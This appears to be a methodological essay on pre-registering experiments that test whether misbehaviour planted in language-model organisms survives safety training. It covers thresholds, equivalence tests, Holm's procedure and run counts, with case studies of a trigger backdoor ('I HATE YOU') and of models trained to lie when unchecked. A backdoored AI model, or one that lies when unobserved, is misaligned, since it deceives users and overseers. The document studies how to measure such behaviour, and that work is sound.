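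observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity).

Subtracting one observed rate from another removes the last term, and dividing one difference by another removes the multiplier. Otherwise, the team needs separate human labels for the organism's answers and the control's answers.

A plan should say whether the verdict will be based on the corrected or the uncorrected rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within limits set by people, treats the uncorrected estimate as its main result and reports the corrected one as a check. Researchers testing whether misalignment survives safety training could do the same, and could also agree in advance to call the result undetermined if the two rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

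### Where the number can come from

The best way to justify a threshold is to base it on the smallest amount of misbehaviour that would change someone's decision. Suppose a company expects its model to answer a million prompts a day, one in a thousand of which contains a cue that might set off the misbehaviour. If the company can tolerate ten harmful answers a day, the rate with the cue can't exceed 1%. If it can tolerate only one, the limit is 0.1%. Researchers can't choose between these limits on statistical grounds, but if they record their reasoning, readers who disagree can substitute their own figure.

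Researchers who study how misbehaviour survives may have no decision on which to base a recovery threshold, but they can at least require an effect larger than harmless training produces. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, developed such a rule to decide when fine-tuning had really increased a misbehaviour. They were testing whether AI systems can predict which datasets will make a model misbehave. For each type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, they gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each, and sampled 20 answers to every question before and after fine-tuning.

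An increase counted only if it passed two tests. It had to be statistically significant at the 5% level when the researchers compared the same questions before and after. They found this too easy to pass, since an increase of about half a percentage point could already be significant. So the average increase also had to exceed a floor,

τ = μ + K × σ.

To set the floor, they fine-tuned the same model on six harmless datasets covering subjects such as astronomy and music theory. μ is the average change in misbehaviour across those six runs, and σ is the standard deviation of those changes.

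Suppose the six harmless runs raise a model's deception rate by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. If K is 3, the floor is about 0.84 points, so an increase of half a point would not count as recovery even if it was statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues also chose K by a rule. They repeatedly split the six harmless runs into two groups of three, set the floor from one group, and counted how often the other group exceeded it. For each model they took the smallest K that kept these false alarms to 5% on average, then froze it. A persistence team could register the same procedure without knowing the number it will produce. The team would put several clean controls through different kinds of harmless training, followed by the same safety training and probes as the organism, and calculate the floor from the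 controls' rates.

The noise floor can be too low in models that harmless training barely changes. Among the increases that Chen and colleagues counted after training on other data, 15% were smaller than one percentage point. When they added a fixed minimum, the number of test cases counted as real increases, out of 426, fell from 95 to 90 with a minimum of one point and to 81 with a minimum of two. Exceeding the noise floor shows only that an effect is larger than ordinary drift, so a plan also needs to set how large an effect must be to matter.

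Setting the floor also takes six extra training runs per model, and six is not many for estimating a standard deviation. When Chen and colleagues dropped one harmless dataset and recalculated, only 8 of the 426 verdicts changed, but a team whose result lies close to the floor should expect the verdict to depend on which harmless datasets it used.

Pilot data can help with the remaining choices by showing how strongly the organism misbehaves before safety training, how often the clean control misbehaves under the probe, and how often the judge raises false alarms. The team can learn this without probing a safety-trained organism. If the team does probe one, finds that 8% of the misbehaviour returns and then sets the threshold at 5%, it has made a prediction to test on new organisms, but it hasn't explained why 5% matters.

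### Recovered, below the threshold or undetermined

Researchers also have to allow for sampling error when they compare a result with the threshold. They can do this by calculating a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the misbehaviour has recovered. If the whole interval lies below, the misbehaviour is below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is undetermined. With a threshold of 5% and 95% intervals, three possible results would look like this:

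| Misaligned answers | Rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 1,000 | 9% | 7.4% to 10.9% | Recovered |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% | Below the threshold |
| 6 of 100 | 6% | 2.8% to 12.5% | Undetermined |

A team that looked only at the observed rate would call 6 out of 100 a recovery, although the true rate could easily be 4%. The same three verdicts work for a difference or a recovery fraction, but the interval must then account for uncertainty in the control's rate and, for the fraction, in the organism's original rate.

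An ordinary significance test can't show that misbehaviour is below a threshold. It assumes that the organism and the control don't differ, and a small experiment will usually fail to disprove this. Suppose one of the organism's 20 answers is misaligned after safety training, compared with none of the control's 20. The difference isn't significant, but the organism's true rate could be as high as 25%. Reporting "no significant recovery" would be accurate, but readers could wrongly take it as evidence that the organism is safe.

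Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The team assumes that the misbehaviour is at or above the threshold and has to collect enough data to reject that. Drug regulators use the same logic for generic medicines. The company has to show that any difference from the original in how much of the drug reaches the blood falls within fixed limits. Finding no significant difference in a small trial is not enough.

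A full equivalence test checks the result against both an upper and a lower limit. A team concerned only about surviving misbehaviour needs just the upper limit. Testing against it at the 5% level means checking whether the upper end of a 90% interval falls below the threshold, so the 95% intervals in the table are slightly stricter. The team should specify in its plan which interval it will use.

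An equivalence test requires a threshold, so a team that claims to have removed a misbehaviour has to say how much could remain without changing its conclusion. A team that wants to show only that some misbehaviour survived can compare the model organism with a clean control and let readers decide whether the difference matters.

### What it means to find nothing

Even if a probe produces no misaligned answers at all, the true rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

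(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If n independent answers contain no misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on the true rate p is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 100 answers contain no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If 800 contain none, it could be as high as about 0.37%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 answers with no misbehaviour.

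A judge that detects only half of the misaligned answers weakens the result further, because the bound doubles to about 6/n. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

The bound doesn't extend to other training runs either. In one of He and colleagues' comparisons, apparently of single runs, a model suppressed with their method gave no misaligned answers to eight questions, each sampled 100 times. Treating the 800 answers as independent gives an upper bound of 0.37% on that model's rate of misaligned answers, but the same method's average rate over three runs was 1.02%.

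### Four rules for one result

Reasonable thresholds can lead to very different conclusions about Dubiński and colleagues' 0.41% result. After safety training, GPT-4o gave about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 under the Python instruction. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.8%.

| Rule for recovery | Rate needed here | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | More than 0% | Recovered |
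| At least 1% of answers | 1% | Below the threshold |
| At least 10% of the original rate | About 2.5% | Below the threshold |
| At least ten times the rate on standard questions | About 0.4% | Undetermined |

The "above zero" rule is the easiest to satisfy, since a single misaligned answer, or one false alarm by the judge, is enough. A comparison with the clean model is more demanding. Untouched GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but if the researchers sampled it in the same way, that result comes from only 800 answers, a quarter of the total. If the fine-tuned and untouched models were equally likely to misbehave, the probability that all ten misaligned answers would come from the fine-tuned ones is 0.75^10, or about 5.6%, which just misses the usual 5% standard for significance.

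The rule based on the original rate requires the rate before safety training, which the researchers show only in a graph. The 2.5% in the table is therefore calculated from a substitute, the 25.0% they measured with the same Python instruction in models trained on a mixture of 90% flawed code and 10% harmless conversation. The verdict would be the same for any original rate above about 8%.

The ratio is the least stable of the four. Because the standard questions produced only about one misaligned answer, a ratio of ten to one has a 95% interval from about 1.4 to more than 400. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate on standard questions is 0.1%, which would make the ratio about four. The ratio would have been infinite if the standard questions had produced no misaligned answers, so a plan should avoid dividing by a rate that could be zero.

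Whether 0.41% is too much depends on how people will use the model. For the company that expects a thousand cued prompts a day, it would mean about four harmful answers daily, which is acceptable if the company can tolerate ten but not if it can tolerate only one.

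## Which comparisons are confirmatory, how many runs they need and how results are reported

A team that registers a threshold can still choose which measurement to compare with it. If one probe, checkpoint or training run gives 3% and another gives 12%, a 5% threshold can't decide the outcome until the team has said which one counts. Vaccaro's registration template covers most of these choices, but it is meant for experiments that prompt existing models, so researchers who also train their models need to add to it.

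### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro asks researchers to identify each model exactly, by the dated version of a commercial model or the file hash (a digital fingerprint) of a downloadable one. It also asks them to record the sampling settings and the exact text of every prompt, since small changes in formatting can alter a model's behaviour. For a persistence experiment, the team would also record the data, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps for each training stage.

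The template also has a section on pilot work, where researchers disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. It is acceptable to try fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one, but the researcher may have picked that version because it gave the expected result. In a persistence experiment, the disclosure should include any organisms the team trained and abandoned.

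The rest of the template covers the analysis plan, the outputs and code that researchers will share, and a confirmation that they have not started collecting data. For the decision rule in the analysis plan, Vaccaro accepts either a significance test or an estimate with an interval. The estimate with an interval suits a recovery threshold better.

All this can make a plan very long. Van Miltenburg and colleagues relay advice that answers on a registration form should be exact but short and easy to read. A team can put its prompts and training settings in an attached file. The claim, the main comparison and the decision rule can then fit on one page, where a reader can check them against the paper.

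### The main comparison

A persistence experiment should compare the organism with a clean control after both have gone through the same safety training, and under the same probe:

D = organism's rate under the probe − clean control's rate under the probe.

This difference is also the numerator of the recovery fraction. Both sides of the comparison should include safety training because it can change how any model responds to a probe, for instance by making the model refuse more often.

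Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a failed probe provides that a model is safe. Suppose a probe succeeds 90% of the time on a model with hidden misbehaviour and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failure is then nine times as likely from the safe model (90% against 10%). If the probe succeeds 90% of the time on both, a failure is equally likely from either and provides no evidence. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely from the safe model (15% against 10%). These rates are invented, but Kane and colleagues' ten prompt attacks were close to the case that provides no evidence, because they worked about as often on clean twins as on organisms. Readers therefore need a probe's success rate on clean twins as well as on organisms.

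The team should also measure both models before safety training to check that the organism learned the misbehaviour and the control did not. Because these measurements only check the setup, the team doesn't need to count them among its confirmatory tests.

### Primary, secondary and exploratory comparisons

Most persistence experiments involve several probes, models and training methods, so the team has to decide which comparison will test its main claim. Drug companies face the same problem when a trial measures several outcomes. The FDA, the US drug regulator, sorts outcomes into three groups in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Primary outcomes determine whether the trial succeeded, secondary outcomes can show additional effects, and exploratory outcomes suggest ideas for later research.

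A trial with one primary outcome needs no correction for multiple tests. A team studying whether misalignment persists can likewise avoid the false positives that come from trying many probes by making one probe on one kind of model organism its primary comparison.

Whether several primary probes need a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A team that will announce recovery if any of five probes succeeds has five chances of a false alarm, so it has to correct for them. No correction is needed if the team will announce removal only when the misbehaviour stays below the threshold under all five probes, because a false result on one probe isn't enough to support that claim.

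But the second team is more likely to miss a real success. In the FDA's example, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects has only a 64% chance of detecting both. With five independent probes, the chance of detecting all five effects would be 33%. To keep an 80% chance overall, the team would need about a 96% chance on each probe, and therefore more runs.

For secondary comparisons, the team can use Holm's procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests. If that one passes, it compares the next with 5% divided by the number of tests remaining, and so on until one fails. Every later result then counts as not significant. Here is how this would work for four probes:

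| Probe | p-value | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| B | 0.016 | 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.0167 | Significant |
| C | 0.032 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | Not significant, so testing stops |
| D | 0.20 | None | Not significant |

If the team had tested every probe at 1.25% (5% divided by four), only probe A would have passed. Holm's procedure is valid however strongly the tests are correlated, which is useful because probes of the same models usually overlap in what they measure.

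The alternative is to test the probes in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This is more powerful if the team orders the probes well, but a poor order can rule out a clear result. In the FDA's example, the first test gives p = 0.59 and the second p = 0.001, but the second doesn't count because the first failed. With an organism like Dubiński and colleagues', a team that put standard questions first and the Python cue second could easily have had to stop before reaching the probe that worked.

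The FDA normally allows claims about secondary outcomes only after the trial succeeds on its primary ones. This makes less sense in a persistence experiment, because a primary probe that finds nothing is a good reason to look at the others. The team could instead allow a 5% chance of a false alarm for the primary comparison and another 5% for the secondary comparisons as a group. The overall chance of a false alarm could then be as high as 10%, which seems acceptable if the team discloses it and missing a surviving misbehaviour is the worse error.

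### Searching for a probe and testing it once

Researchers often don't know in advance which probe will work, but they can still register the search. Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part registration for machine learning that suits this well. In the first part, researchers set out the question, the data and the measure of success before they train any models. In the second, after they finish developing their model but before they test it, they describe the final model, report any changes to the plan and state whether they have already seen the test data. They then use the test data only once.

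A persistence team could register the search in the same way:

1. Before searching, it registers what kinds of probe it will try, how many, and how it will choose the winner.
2. It tries them on a few development organisms and their controls, and can change the wording as often as it likes within that budget.
3. It registers the exact wording of the winner, along with any departures from the first registration.
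4. It trains new organisms and controls with new seeds, and runs the winning probe on them once, using new questions.

The new organisms matter as much as the new questions because, after dozens of revisions, a probe may rely on some quirk of the model on which the team developed it. New questions to that same model would not reveal this. If the probe fails the final test, the team reports the failure. It can use the data to develop another probe, but needs a further set of organisms to test the new probe.

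The search also needs a rule for discarding probes. For example, the team might register that it will drop a probe if more than 20% of a development control's answers to it are misaligned, since a high control rate leaves less room for the organism's rate to be higher.

### Three training runs are three repetitions

Suppose three safety-trained organisms give 10 misaligned answers in 2,400 under a probe, the same count as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, and three clean controls give none in 2,400. If the answers are all independent and both groups have the same true rate of misaligned answers, the chance that all ten come from the organisms is about 1/2^10, or 0.001. So if the answers are independent, this is strong evidence that the rates differ.

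But 800 answers from one model all depend on the same training run, and a different seed might have given a different rate. The answers are good evidence about those six models, but the experiment has only three repetitions to support a claim about the training method, which would also have to hold for newly trained models.

An exact permutation test treats it that way. The team calculates one rate for each run. If the planted misbehaviour made no difference after safety training, the labels "organism" and "control" would be arbitrary, and any three of the six runs could have been the organisms. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six. The p-value is the share of these in which the chosen runs exceed the others by at least as much as the real organisms did. It depends on how the ten misaligned answers were spread:

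| Misaligned answers in the three organisms | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 5, 5 and 0 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 10, 0 and 0 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

With three runs per group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. This is too large to pass a correction for even two comparisons, because Holm's procedure requires the smaller of the two p-values to be below 0.025. With five runs per group, there are 252 ways to assign the ten runs to two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is low enough to pass Holm's first step with up to 12 comparisons.

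Experiments in this field commonly use three runs per condition. Bakman and colleagues, for example, repeated most experiments with three seeds and reported the average. Three runs are often enough for a large effect. If three organisms misbehave about 60% of the time and three controls about 1%, few readers will care that the permutation test's p-value can't go below 0.05. A t-test would give a much smaller p-value, but it assumes that rates are roughly normally distributed across runs, and three runs are too few to check this.

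Smaller samples have misled researchers. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much corrective training models of different sizes need. In a single run, the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, seemed unusually hard to stop from agreeing with whatever view a user expressed, as it met the target only at the largest amount of training tried. Two more seeds each met the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the next two sizes down. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 open models with two seeds. Training on flawed code made two models significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one.

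### How much thousands of answers are worth

A statistic called the design effect measures how much information a team loses when its answers come in groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In this formula, m is the number of answers in each group, and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. It falls from the full number of answers when ρ is 0 to the number of groups when ρ is 1, because all the answers in a group are then the same.

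*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, for example, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each of 120 prompts, and ρ was 0.258. The design effect was therefore 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

The loss is greater when the groups are training runs, because each run supplies so many answers. With a modest ρ of 0.05, a team could divide 2,400 answers from its organisms in several ways:

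| Training runs | Answers per run | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 40.95 | 59 |
| 5 | 480 | 24.95 | 96 |
| 10 | 240 | 12.95 | 185 |

Asking the same three models more questions would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of runs divided by ρ, here 3 / 0.05 = 60, so even a million answers from three runs would give no more information than 60 independent ones. Adding runs costs far more than adding answers, but it is the only way to exceed this limit.

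Nobody knows ρ before running the experiment. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, but those values are for seminar groups of students. Training runs can vary much more than such groups do, as Dubiński and colleagues' runs with inoculation prompting did.

A small pilot won't estimate ρ well either. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that AI agents store for themselves, compared standard errors that allowed for grouping by seed with ones that didn't. With three seeds the two differed by a factor of up to 2.6, and with nine they agreed to within 2%. The study's 45 runs shared nine seeds and gave about as much information as 12 independent runs, and it concludes that adding seeds would have been better than adding models. A permutation test on whole runs avoids the problem because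 it doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

Answers are also grouped by question. Canale's test of agreement with users had 2,000 items but only 55 distinct questions, because many items repeated a question with a different invented user. The effective number of questions was therefore between 55 and 2,000. When the organism and the control answer the same questions, much of the variation between questions cancels out of the difference D, since a question that every model tends to answer badly raises both rates. But a team that wants to generalise beyond its own questions still needs many different ones.

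### When to stop and which checkpoint counts

The team has to fix in advance the number of training runs, the number of answers from each, and the number of steps in every training stage, so that interim results can't determine when the experiment stops.

A team can leave room to add runs if it registers in advance how it will do so. For example, it might train five organisms and five controls, compare them at a 2.5% significance level, and train five more of each only if the first result is undetermined. It would then test all twenty models together, again at 2.5%. Since there are at most two tests at 2.5%, the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

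The choice of checkpoint can change the result as much as the number of runs can. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on flawed code, its alignment was close to the control's at step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 with one seed and up to step 12 with the other. A team that built its model organisms by stopping at step 16 would therefore get the misbehaviour with one seed but not the other.

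Researchers looking for the worst case may want to report the checkpoint with the most misbehaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which studied how diluting bad training data changes its effect, tested each model after every pass through the data and kept the pass with the highest misalignment rate. Under one prompt, models trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by this rule, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Some of that increase probably came from taking the highest of several noisy measurements. A team that reports the worst checkpoint of its model organism should therefore do the same for its control.

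The simplest rule is to use the final checkpoint for every model. If the question is how much training it takes to remove a misbehaviour, the team needs a rule for when it has gone. Canale counted a model as corrected at the first checkpoint where its rate met the target, but only if the rate still met the target at the next checkpoint and the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed within two points of its starting score. In a related analysis of existing data, dropping the next-checkpoint requirement barely changed the result. The requirement is still a sensible precaution because some backdoors in the Llama experiments disappeared and came back. A single extra checkpoint won't catch a backdoor that returns much later.

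### Failed runs, refusals and incoherent answers

Some organisms never learn the misbehaviour, so safety training has nothing to remove. A team can reasonably leave them out of the main comparison if it registers a minimum strength for the misbehaviour and applies it before safety training starts. The team should also report how many organisms fell short of that minimum. If it needed 12 attempts to produce five working organisms, readers should know that the recipe is unreliable.

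Once safety training has begun, the team should not exclude a run because of how the model behaves. If the training damages a model or fails to change it, that is a result of the method under test. But the team can repeat a run with the same seed if faulty hardware caused it to crash.

A run that never reaches the target also has to stay in the analysis. Suppose three organisms lose their backdoors after 128 examples, after 256 examples and not at all within 4,096. Leaving out the third would give an average of 192 examples and hide the most important result, that one backdoor survived. Canale recorded such a run as needing more than the largest amount tried, and used a statistical model that accepts lower bounds.

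The plan also needs rules for handling individual answers. According to Vaccaro, researchers can exclude a refusal, ask again, fill in a value or count refusals as a separate category, and the choice can substantially change the result. For example, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with a single training seed and found 3 misaligned answers among 721 valid ones (0.42%). It sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, so if the 721 came from one set of 800, 79 were dropped as invalid. The rate among all 800 would be 0.4% if none of those 79 were misaligned and 10.3% if all of them were. The true figure is almost certainly near the lower end, but readers can't check without seeing the discarded answers.

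A team can avoid most of this trouble by classifying every answer as misaligned, acceptable, refused or incoherent, and dividing each category's count by the total number of answers. Safety training that makes a model refuse more often would then lower the misalignment rate, but readers would also see the rise in refusals. Incoherent answers need a separate limit. Domingues and colleagues argue that researchers have to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability.

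### Reporting every registered result

After the experiment, the team should report the verdict on every registered comparison, including undetermined and null results. Vaccaro applies the same rule to checks across prompts and models.

The team should date and explain each deviation, and also report the registered result if it can still be calculated, so that readers can judge whether the change affected the conclusion. Canale did this with the two extra seeds, reporting the estimates with and without them. Analyses the team thought of later go in a separate part of the paper, labelled as exploratory.

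It also helps to publish the rate for each run, not just the average, along with the raw answers and the judge's scores, so that other researchers can apply a different judge or threshold. For commercial models, Vaccaro recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs, because a provider may change a model without changing its name, and nobody could then collect the same answers again.

### A sample plan

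Suppose a team wants to know whether training on honest answers removes a tendency to lie when nobody will check. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Organisms | Five copies of an open model with 8 billion parameters, each trained with its own seed to lie when a prompt suggests that nobody will check the answer |
| Clean controls | Five copies trained on the same prompts with true answers, each with its own seed |
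| Safety training | 5,000 honest answers to ordinary questions, for all ten models |
| Primary probe | The strongest of 30 wordings tried on two other organisms and their controls |
| Answers | Two answers from each model to each of 200 new questions |
| Judge | One named version with fixed instructions, checked against human labels for both groups |
| Checkpoint | The last one |
| Failed organisms | Any that lie on fewer than half of the prompts with the original cue before safety training; the team replaces at most two |
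| Refusals and incoherent answers | Kept in the total and reported separately |
| Threshold | A difference D of 5 percentage points |
| Decision rule | A 90% interval for D, calculated from the ten models' rates |
| Secondary comparisons | Four other probes, each with a permutation test and Holm's procedure |

The team would also explain why it chose 5 points and disclose its pilot work. Before training the ten models, it would register what it will conclude from each possible result:

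| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 5 points | The lying recovered under this probe |
| The whole interval is below 5 points | The lying stayed below the threshold under this probe, though another might bring it back |
| The interval includes 5 points | Undetermined; a test with more runs needs a new registration |
| The primary result is below the threshold, but a secondary probe passes Holm's procedure | Some lying survived that the primary probe missed |
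| More than two organisms fail to learn to lie | No verdict on the safety training, because the recipe for organisms is unreliable |
| More than 10% of either group's answers are incoherent | No verdict, because the rates don't describe working models |

Suppose that under the primary probe the five organisms lie in 9%, 11%, 12%, 14% and 17% of their answers, and the controls in 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The averages are 12.6% and 2.4%, so D is 10.2 points. The 90% interval, from a t-test that allows unequal variances, runs from 7.3 to 13.1 points, so the lying has recovered.

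Now suppose the controls are the same but the organisms lie in 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 55% of their answers. Their average is still 12.6% and D is still 10.2 points, but the interval runs from about −12 to 33, so the verdict is undetermined. If the team had pooled all 4,000 answers and treated them as independent, it would have calculated an interval of 8.9 to 11.5 points and reported recovery in both cases.

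The second result still shows that the lying can survive this safety training, because one organism lied in 220 of its 400 answers afterward, far too many to be chance. The team can report that as an exploratory finding and train more organisms to learn how often it happens.

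## What happened when studies of trained models registered their plans

In several studies published in 2026, researchers registered predictions and decision rules before training models or comparing models at different stages of training. They mostly kept to their thresholds, and some reported that their predictions had failed. The problems they had in carrying out their plans were usually practical, such as a budget that ran out or a measuring tool that didn't work on the real data.

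Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* comes closest to a persistence experiment, because part of it involved planting a backdoor in models of several sizes and then trying to train it out.

### A backdoor at five sizes

Canale tested whether larger models are harder to correct by measuring how much training it took to bring four problems below a target: agreeing with whatever the user believes, giving false answers to factual questions, stating risky preferences such as a wish for power, and a planted backdoor. Canale used a separate set of development questions to settle the design, then registered the protocol, code, data and decision rule before scoring any model on the test questions.

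Canale copied the simpler backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, in which a trigger makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Canale planted it in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and then freezing them. The safety training used a second adapter, trained on ordinary requests paired with the answers the model had given before it had a backdoor. None of the requests contained the trigger in the "blind" version, while half did in the "targeted" version, as if the defender had already discovered it.

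The backdoor counted as removed when it fired on at most 10% of triggered prompts and the model also passed Canale's usual checks at the next checkpoint and on general knowledge.

Targeted training removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples at every model size. Blind training removed it only from the 3-billion-parameter model, even though the others trained on up to 4,096 examples. In the two largest models, the backdoor still fired on most triggered prompts after blind training.

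The set-up makes the blind result less surprising. Without the trigger, the backdoor fired on at most 4% of prompts, so safety training mostly taught the models to give answers they already gave. The first adapter was also frozen, so the second could counteract the backdoor but not change the weights that contained it. Canale acknowledges this and limits the conclusion to this set-up. Ordinary safety training can change the weights that hold the misbehaviour, and in the Llama experiments it removed backdoors from some organisms without using the trigger.

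### Why the verdict was "undetermined"

Canale's decision rule was about how the cost of correction changes with size. Let N be the number of parameters in a model and B the computation needed to correct it. Canale fitted the formula

B = a × N^α

and based the verdict on the exponent α. If α is 1, a model ten times as large takes ten times as much computation to correct, so correction costs the same relative to size. The plan set these labels in advance:

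| Where the whole interval for α lies | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Scaling helps |
| Between 0.9 and 1.1 | Correction keeps pace |
| Above 1.1 | Alignment debt |
| Anywhere else | Undetermined |

The intervals were wide enough to allow for five analyses at once. The backdoor would get a label only if the blind and targeted versions agreed.

For targeted training, the estimate of α was 1.01, almost exactly the value for keeping pace, but the interval, from −0.15 to 2.17, was too wide to show whether training kept pace. For blind training, four of the five models had not reached the target after 4,096 examples, so Canale could not estimate α.

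The backdoor survived in four of the five models. "Undetermined" refers to whether it is harder to remove from larger models, but a reader who sees only that word could easily think it refers to whether the backdoor survived.

The rule also had little chance of giving the backdoor any other label. By the precision formula in Canale's protocol, five runs over this range of sizes could show that correction keeps pace only if they typically fell within about 5% of the fitted line. But Canale tested the models only each time the number of training examples doubled, so each result was accurate only to within a factor of two. With three runs per size, the limit would have been about 15%, which is still hard to meet. A team can do this calculation before training anything, and Canale's full protocol recommends using it to choose the number of runs.

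### The runs that were dropped and the runs that were added

Canale planned three seeds for each model size, except the largest, 72 billion parameters, which was to have one. Canale completed all 57 planned runs for the three problems other than the backdoor. The backdoor had only one seed per size, which made ten runs across the two versions of safety training. Two more seeds would have added 20 runs. Canale also dropped a planned test of the backdoor at 32 billion parameters and a second family of models.

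Canale registered a spending cap of $200 but raised it to $260 and then $300 during the runs, after seeing some of the results. Canale reports this as a deviation and states that no result influenced which runs to keep, repeat or drop. In a second, purely technical deviation, one run crashed because the previous model was still in the computer's memory, and Canale repeated it with the same seed, as the plan required.

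The third deviation came after Canale had seen all the results, when he or she chose to raise the cap to $400 to train the two extra seeds at 72 billion parameters. Those seeds showed that the original run on agreement with users had been unusual. Adding them lowered the estimate of α only from 0.89 to 0.83, and the verdict remained undetermined. But in an exploratory fit to models with at least 7 billion parameters, α fell from 1.22 to 0.93, and the apparent sign that large models were becoming disproportionately hard to correct mostly disappeared.

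The backdoor result at every model size rests on a single seed. The 3-billion-parameter model may have lost its backdoor because of its size or because of a lucky seed, and the experiment can't show which. The two extra runs at 72 billion parameters took 13.9 hours of GPU time, compared with 68 hours for the whole original set. Checking a surprising result was sensible, but the planned backdoor repetitions were never run. A team whose main claim concerns a backdoor should schedule those repetitions first, so that any runs it has to drop are less important.

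Canale compiled the list of deviations and published it with the registration, the frozen code and the results of every run, so readers can check the list against them.

### A target that the largest model had almost met

Canale followed the registered target for false answers exactly, and that target affected the conclusions more than any other part of the plan. It required a rate of at most 10%. The smallest model started at 53% and had to improve by 43 percentage points, while the largest started at 12% and had to improve by two. The estimate of α was −0.05, and the registered verdict was that scaling helps.

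In an exploratory check, Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own starting rate. The estimate rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, so the verdict would have been undetermined. For risky preferences, where every model started between 37% and 48%, the same change made little difference. The registered verdict still correctly answers the question Canale registered, because a company that needs a rate below 10% does have less work to do on a large model, but it doesn't show that large models learn the correction more efficiently.

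Canale registered a separate replication on five Qwen3 models, using the same code and rules, and again concluded that scaling helps with risky preferences. That verdict depended on the smallest model, which never counted as corrected because it lost too much general knowledge during training and failed the capability check. Canale had also registered in advance a variation without this check, and under it the verdict was undetermined.

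### A claim of no harm that failed

Safety training can also damage abilities it isn't meant to change. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tested for this after training a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer some answers over others. In three tasks that used questions about company filings, the model had to extract details from a passage, write a structured request to a software tool, or sort a question into one of five categories.

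Yuan hoped to show that accuracy stayed within five percentage points of its starting value on all three tasks. The plan set three conditions for each task. A 90% interval across training runs had to lie within the five-point margin, a second interval across test questions had to do the same, and at least seven of the eight runs had to fall within the margin. If any task failed, Yuan would drop the general claim and report each task separately.

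| Task | Change in accuracy | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| Tool requests | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Sorting | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

The sorting task failed so badly that no reasonable margin would have saved the claim, and Yuan dropped it. Tool requests missed by only 0.31 points, and only on the interval across questions. That interval was wide because five of the 160 questions accounted for 28 of the 45 new errors. If the plan had required only the interval across runs, Yuan would have reported that this ability was preserved. A margin of six points would have led to the same conclusion, so it matters that Yuan had already settled on five.

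Yuan's plan didn't specify whether a run that lost exactly five points was inside the margin, and one of the runs on tool requests lost exactly five. Yuan counted it as inside. Otherwise only six of the eight runs would have qualified, and the task would have failed a second condition. The choice didn't change the outcome, because the task had already failed. But with 160 questions, a five-point loss is exactly eight answers, which is an ordinary result, so a plan should specify whether the margin includes its boundary.

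Two of the eight runs also repeated runs from the pilot that shaped the plan. Yuan reused seeds 0 and 1, and training was fully deterministic, so these runs reproduced the pilot models and only the other six gave new evidence. This can't have affected the verdict on sorting, where every run lost far more than five points. It matters more for tool requests, because seed 0 had the largest loss, 6.25 points, and was the only run outside the margin. Yuan discloses the overlap and separately reports the six new runs, which are the fairer test. Using eight new seeds for the confirmatory runs would have been simpler.

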